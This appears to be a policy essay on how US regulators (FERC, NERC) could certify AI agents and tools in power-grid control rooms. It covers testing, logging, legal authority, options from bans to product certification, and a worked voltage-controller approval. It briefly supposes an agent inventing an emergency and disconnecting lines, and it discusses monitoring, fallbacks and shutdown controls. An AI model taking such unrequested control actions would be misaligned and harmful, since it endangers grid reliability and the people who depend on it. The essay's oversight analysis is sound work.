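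Air traffic control offers a precedent. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents using a regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers, and expert instructors help judge the results. Grid instructors could assess an operator and an AI tool together in the same way, which would reveal more than testing each separately.

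All these measures depend on logs. CISA recommends recording the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. For a control room, the record should also include the model version, what the operator's screen showed, how long the decision took and the command that followed. Alberta's TOP-001 already accepts operator logs and time-stamped voice recordings as evidence, which could help explain why an operator agreed with the tool. An investigator should be able to replay the event and see what the operator could have known at the time.

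### Operators also make mistakes

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that operators also make mistakes without AI, especially when overloaded. ERCOT argues that decision support can help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Picault and Goubet (2026) add in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that experienced operators have growing workloads and little time to mentor newcomers. They suggest that an AI assistant could help trainees learn to use simulation software.

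The results on the two easier faults in Amazu and colleagues' experiment support the claim about speed. The evidence on workload is less favourable. In another control-room experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants who followed the AI's suggestions more closely had better situational awareness and performed better, but they also had a higher workload. Participants chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the better performers may have been more capable to begin with.

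Operators who approve everything an AI tool recommends could make fewer bad decisions than operators working alone. For example, if operators alone handle 5% of overloads badly and the tool gives bad advice on 1%, an operator who always accepted the advice would make a fifth as many bad decisions. Closer review could make the results worse if operators often replaced good advice with poorer ideas of their own.

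In that case, though, the improvement comes entirely from the tool, and the operator provides no protection when the tool is wrong. A utility that wants a certifier to count human review as a safeguard should have to show that its operators catch planted errors in the time they would have on the job. If it can't, the certifier should require the same tests, run-time limits and automatic fallback as for a tool in active control.

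## Ways to certify AI under existing law

FERC and NERC can set rules for utilities that use AI, but probably not for most of the companies that build it. NERC could bar AI agents from operating covered systems, certify that a utility can manage AI, approve each use before it goes live, or require utilities to buy products that an outside laboratory has certified. Each option would need a new standard or a change to NERC's rules, but probably not a new law.

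### Does section 215 cover AI vendors?

Section 215 gives FERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, which do not include a company that sells a voltage controller to a utility. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an International Society of Automation briefing based on research by former NERC chief security officer Tim Roxey, also concludes that such rules typically bind owners and operators but not suppliers. When FERC ordered the supply chain standards in 2016, it told NERC not to put duties directly on vendors.

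The answer is less clear when the vendor also runs the software. The legal definition of the bulk power system, which NERC quoted in its 2024 comments to the Department of Energy, includes "control systems necessary for operating" a transmission network. A contractor that controls solar plants for their owners is probably an operator, and NERC could register it as one.

A developer whose hosted language model chose which breakers to open would be harder to classify. FERC could argue that the developer was operating a control system. The developer could reply that it only sold computing, and that the utility decided to connect the model's output to breakers. The developer probably has the better argument if the utility sets the model's permissions and can turn it off. FERC couldn't count on winning in court, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law after a 2024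 Supreme Court decision.

The word "user" doesn't help much in certifying AI. Large data centres are users because they draw power from the grid, so an AI developer with a big enough data centre could end up on NERC's registry. But the standards would cover the building's electricity use, not the models the developer trains there.

NERC therefore can't make a typical developer test its model on grid problems or report a fault. It can only restrict what utilities use, and a developer that doesn't care about selling to utilities could ignore the restriction.

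Section 215 also doesn't authorize FERC or NERC to set safety standards for electric facilities. They would have to justify a rule on AI by the risk of instability or cascading failures on the bulk power system. Other regulators would have to address an AI mistake that injured a line worker but didn't threaten the wider grid. The EU's rules, by contrast, cover health and safety directly.

FERC might also be able to oversee AI in dispatch through its authority over wholesale electricity rates and the practices that directly affect them. It could require PJM or MISO to explain how a trained model sets dispatch and prices. This authority largely excludes the main Texas market and would be a poor basis for rules on relays.

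### The four options

| | Bar AI agents | Certify the utility | Approve each use | Certify products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | A new reliability standard | Changes to NERC's certification rules, or a new standard | A new standard modelled on PRC-012 | A new standard that limits what utilities can use |
| Evidence required | Proof that no agent has permission to operate equipment | Staff, procedures, an AI inventory and past decisions | Tests of one system in one place | Laboratory tests of a fixed version |
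| Who pays at first | The utility, which also loses any benefits | The utility and NERC | The utility and the reviewer | The vendor |
| Updates | Check that no update adds control functions | The utility decides under its own process | Allowed within agreed limits, otherwise a new review | Retest, or allow changes agreed in advance |
| Likely failure | Operators approve an agent's actions without checking them | A well-run utility uses a bad model | Reviewers fall behind | A product passes in the laboratory and fails on a real grid |

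Electricity customers would eventually pay most of the cost in every case. Utilities generally recover compliance costs through their rates, vendors build them into prices, and NERC charges its own costs to the companies that serve customers.

### Alrich's case for a bar

Alrich argues in Energy Central that people accept a risky technology on two conditions. They need a reliable way to assess the risk beforehand, and they need confidence that the supplier will fix any serious problem or at least warn them about it. He thinks language models fail on both counts:

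1. The grid needs complete certainty that an agent able to disconnect a line will never invent an emergency and do so.
2. Nobody can definitively audit a language model, because it is too complex for a person to understand.
3. Nobody can definitively fix a fault in one. The supplier can only add an ad hoc control, and the same problem may return in a slightly different form.
4. AI agents should therefore never control systems that operate or monitor the BES.

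Existing grid equipment isn't certain to work correctly. About one relay operation in 20 is wrong, and the grid keeps running because operators plan for the loss of any one line or generator. Requiring that no single mistake do more damage than the grid can withstand is more reasonable than requiring certainty.

An agent with broad permissions could easily fail this weaker test. If it can open any combination of 40 breakers, there are more than a trillion possibilities (2⁴⁰), more than engineers can study. If conventional software lets the agent open only one breaker at a time, and reruns contingency analysis before allowing another, there are 40 cases to check at each step.

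The claim about audits is partly right. Alrich contrasts language models with expert systems, which use readable if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. But much of the software that already controls critical equipment is too complex to verify completely. Roxey's briefing describes how US nuclear plants replaced the circuit boards behind some safety functions with small digital controllers. The new software was well over 20,000 lines long, and some engineers consider 20,000 lines the limit for formal proof. Plant owners proposed performance tests instead, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually approved the upgrades.

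Engineers can still read those 20,000 lines and trace a fault to one of them, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model. The nuclear example shows only that a regulator can accept software without a complete proof. For some extremely high-impact systems, engineers also enclosed the complex controller in a simple logic device they could test fully. A utility could do the same with an AI agent, and the auditor would then focus on the device.

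Alrich's point about fixes is stronger. A programmer can often remove a bug for good, while retraining a model may only make a fault rarer. Even so, Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability he gives as an example of a flaw suppliers can fix, took more than one attempt because the first patch was incomplete. A utility can also permanently stop an agent from opening a particular breaker without fixing the model, by removing the agent's permission, but that doesn't help if the agent needs the permission to do its job.

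His own conditions also allow a supplier to warn users about a problem it can't fix. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that AI vendors disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A utility could require this disclosure in a contract, though a warning is useful only if the utility can run the grid without the product.

Alrich's argument therefore supports barring language-model agents from unrestricted control of important equipment, but not from every covered system. It also doesn't apply to small trained models that engineers can test thoroughly or formally verify.

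### Where to draw the line

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* proposes a narrower bar, based on the impact ratings in CIP-002:

| CIP-002 rating | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Advises, and a person decides | May act on its own |
| Medium | Advises, and a person decides | May act on its own |
| Low | May take limited actions on its own | May act on its own |

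The briefing treats generative AI more strictly because generative AI can respond differently to the same input, while other machine learning can be deterministic. This is a poor basis for a rule, because a deterministic model can make the same serious mistake every time.

In one of the briefing's own scenarios, a machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power an electric car charging station can safely draw. An AI assistant recommends a limit based on the forecast, a human operator accepts it, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The proposed rule would have allowed this because the forecasting method was deterministic and a person made the decision. The briefing suggests checking such decisions against live grid data, which would help with any kind of AI.

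The impact ratings also don't account for the combined effect of many small plants that use the same agent. A better rule would be based on the worst thing an agent could do across all the sites where it operates.

Staff from large equipment suppliers took part in the work behind the briefing. Most such suppliers already offer AI products, so they have a commercial interest in a rule that leaves ordinary machine learning alone. A NERC representative also took part. The briefing isn't an official position of the International Society of Automation.

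A temporary ban on language-model agents with unrestricted control would have little downside now, since ERCOT, PJM and EPRI describe no such use. The downside could grow quickly as agents improve, and a standard that takes two or three years to write could take as long to repeal. Khan, PJM's strategy chief, rules out autonomous operation of the grid but warns that "caution cannot be paralysis". A ban should therefore have an expiry date or a clear way for a utility to earn an exemption.

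### Certifying the utility

NERC could add AI to the reviews it already does before a company takes on a major role. A reviewer could ask who is allowed to approve a model, who can turn it off, and what happened the last time the utility rejected an update. CISA recommends keeping much of the evidence the reviewer would need, such as an inventory of AI components and the systems that depend on them.

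This option handles updates well because the utility doesn't need permission for each one. But NERC certifies only reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. FERC counts about 291 of these roles, while NERC reported more than 1,800 registered companies in 2024. Even if every role belonged to a different company, certification would reach only about 16% of registered companies unless NERC extended it to generator operators.

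The certificate also has no fixed term, and a small utility could lose its ability to manage AI when two engineers leave. NERC could require companies to report such departures and renew the AI part of the certificate every three years.

The main weakness is that good management doesn't guarantee a good model. A utility could follow every procedure and still approve a controller that fails in a rare storm, because none of its tests included such a storm.

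### Certifying products in a laboratory

NERC can't order a vendor to have its product tested, but it could order utilities to use only tested products for certain tasks. US workplace regulators similarly bar employers from using many kinds of electrical equipment unless a recognised laboratory has certified it, and manufacturers pay for the tests. Many states also require certified inverters for rooftop solar panels.

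A shared test could be much cheaper than separate ones. If a laboratory charges $600,000 to test a controller and 60 utilities buy the controller, the test costs $10,000 per utility. The vendor could spread the cost further by selling the same product to water companies and factories. But if the vendor updates the controller every month and each update requires a $50,000 retest, retesting would add another $600,000 a year.

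The laboratory would also need a standard to test against. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing, not industrial control. Without an agreed standard, two laboratories could give the same product different results, and vendors could choose the more lenient laboratory. A federal laboratory could reduce this conflict of interest, but Congress or the vendors would have to fund it.

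FERC would need to look closely at how certification would affect competition, a subject on which it doesn't defer to NERC. If only the largest suppliers could afford the test, utilities might have only two or three products to choose from, and the same mistakes might then occur in many control rooms.

Even a careful laboratory can't reproduce every utility's grid, data errors and staffing, so its certificate would be useful evidence for a utility or local reviewer but a weak reason to skip local review.

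### Approving one use: a voltage controller

Suppose a transmission operator wants a reinforcement-learning agent to choose voltage targets for 12 generators every five minutes. PRC-012 probably wouldn't cover the agent, but a new standard could use a similar review.

| Step | Does a rule exist today? |
| --- | --- |
| Classify the computer under CIP-002 | Yes |
| Apply to the reliability coordinator | Only for remedial action schemes |
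| Study the worst commands the limits allow | Only for remedial action schemes |
| Test in stages | No, though CISA recommends it |
| Approve with conditions and an expiry date | No, though remedial action schemes need approval and periodic re-evaluation |
| Keep voltages on schedule during operation | Yes |
| Log the agent's inputs, version and commands | No general requirement |
| Check the security of an update | Yes, for many high- and medium-impact systems |
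| Check whether an update changes decisions | No |
| Report an incident | Only for some serious events and cyberattacks |
| Switch the agent off in an emergency | Yes, the coordinator can order it |
| Withdraw approval | No |

In its application, the utility gives the coordinator the agent's purpose, the model version, the commands the agent can send, the conditions its training data covers, and the controller that will take over if the agent fails. The utility also names an employee who can turn the agent off.

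**Worst-case study.** Conventional software lets each generator's voltage target rise by at most 0.01 times the nominal voltage per interval. Engineers find that each 0.01 rise adds 0.002 times the nominal voltage at a nearby substation, which is at 1.03 times nominal and has a limit of 1.05. If all 12 targets rose by the full 0.01 at once, the substation would reach 1.054. The coordinator therefore requires software that predicts the combined effect and blocks any set of commands that would exceed the limit.

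**Trials.** The utility first tests the agent in a simulator and then adds real control hardware, as CISA suggests. Next, the agent runs on live data for a year but cannot send commands, so the trial includes a summer and a winter peak. For another three months, it controls three generators, and an operator approves each change.

**Approval.** The coordinator approves this version for two years, for use with these 12 generators under the grid conditions in the tests. The approval also allows retraining on newer data if the new version passes the same tests and does no worse on a separate set of emergencies.

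**Updates.** Eight months later, the vendor retrains the agent within those limits, so the utility installs the new version and notifies the coordinator. When the utility wants to add two more generators, it has to apply again, because 14 generators acting together could raise the substation's voltage further.

**Incident.** In the second year, a line is out for maintenance, but because of a database error, both the agent's data and the software that checks its commands show the line as in service. The agent raises the substation's voltage to 1.07 per unit for four minutes before the fallback controller takes over. NERC's event-reporting standard, EOP-004, covers voltage deviations of at least 10% that last 15 minutes or more, so it wouldn't cover this incident. The cybersecurity reporting standard wouldn't apply either, because nobody attacked the system. The coordinator might learn about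 the high voltage without learning that an AI agent caused it.

A new standard could require a report within five working days whenever an agent's command pushed the grid past a limit. It should also require a monthly count of the commands that the software blocked, since a sudden increase could be an early warning.

**Withdrawal.** The coordinator suspends approval, and the generators hold their last safe targets. The utility has to find the cause, correct the database and repeat the tests with other lines missing from the data. If it can't explain what happened, the approval should lapse.

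If three other utilities use the same agent, they need to know quickly. NERC can already send them an alert, but the alert alone can't force them to turn the agent off. The Energy Department can issue emergency orders after the president declares a grid security emergency, but that power covers events like attacks and solar storms, not an ordinary software mistake.

This option provides the best evidence about a particular controller, but it takes a lot of skilled work. If each of the 174 transmission operators proposed two uses a year, the 16 reliability coordinators would receive about 22 applications each. If each review took four months, a coordinator would have about seven in progress at any time. Reviewers should therefore focus on AI that controls equipment and on advisory tools whose output operators rarely have time to check.

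### What federal agencies have begun

As of early December 2026, neither FERC nor NERC appears to have proposed a mandatory standard for AI in dispatch, protection or automatic control. Their public work on AI has mostly concerned data centres. The agenda for FERC's October 2025 reliability conference, in FERC's *Third Supplemental Notice of Reliability Technical Conference* (2025), mentioned AI only in a question about how to forecast the rapidly changing demand of AI data centres. Another question was whether the CIP standards protect the grid well enough against attackers backed by foreign governments.

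The next annual conference, on October 21, 2026, had a similar focus, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). That focus is understandable because on July 22, routine events on PJM's transmission system caused about 3,900 megawatts of large loads to switch to backup power, more than twice the loss in Virginia two years earlier. PJM's account mostly describes the first panel, so it is weak evidence that nobody discussed AI in control rooms. FERC (2026) later invited written comments on issues from the conference or its agenda.

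Despite its headline, Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026) is about rules for data centres as electricity customers, not for AI in grid operations. The two March 2026 cybersecurity rules that MRO (2026) listed for its members cover virtualisation and low-impact systems. FERC's closest work on AI in operations is its October 2026 audit lesson about access through AI tools, which created no new requirement.

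NERC has mostly been supportive of AI. Its 2024 comments listed voltage control and adjusting protection settings among AI's possible uses. The comments don't establish that these uses are safe. NERC called its view preliminary, and its sources included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated material. NERC said it was working with industry on guidance for deploying new technologies. It was also considering using AI to help check companies' compliance, with staff reviewing any violations the AI flagged.

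The Energy Department funds and uses AI tools but doesn't write reliability standards. In November 2026 its officials said AI was helping to find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The National Laboratory of the Rockies has gone further into operations with plans that Kroposki presented in December 2025. They combine a language model with an automated digital twin (a simulation that follows the real grid) and a layer for governing recommendations. If that layer tested each recommendation in the simulation first, it could produce much of the evidence a reviewer would need.

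The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on October 26 and 27, 2026. Its event page, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*, included AI agents in the workshop's scope and called safe integration with existing systems "paramount". A workshop can help experts agree on tests, but it can't require utilities to use them.

### Voluntary guidance or mandatory rules?

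CISA and its partners published the most detailed official guidance in December 2025, and they state that it imposes no requirements. Voluntary guidance has advantages, since agencies can revise it without an industry ballot and can address it to vendors and local distribution companies that NERC can't regulate. In the December guidance, for example, the agencies ask vendors to explain where AI is embedded in their products and to let operators disable it.

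Guidance can also leave the hardest questions open. The agencies tell operators to set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI, but they don't suggest any. In their worked example, the targets for an AI system that predicts generator failures are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms only have to be "rare". An engineer can adapt this to a particular plant, but an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether a utility had complied.

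The grid's history supports mandatory rules for serious risks. Years of guidance didn't stop inverters from disconnecting during faults, and many Texas power plant operators ignored advice on winter preparation after 2011. Advice is especially weak when a utility pays for a precaution that would mostly protect its neighbours.

Roxey's briefing also argues that rules would encourage investment, because companies hesitate to invest in AI when they don't know what regulators will accept. That is plausible, but a bad rule could discourage investment too, and a rule that named a particular test might soon be obsolete.

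NERC could avoid much of this risk by making the basic duties mandatory and leaving the test methods to guidance. A short standard could require utilities to list every AI system that can control equipment or strongly influence an operator, record its version and decisions, test it after each change, keep a working fallback and report serious mistakes. Guidance could explain how to test a forecasting system or a voltage controller, and NERC could update it as the technology changed. A utility that used a different method would have to show the auditor that it worked at least as well.
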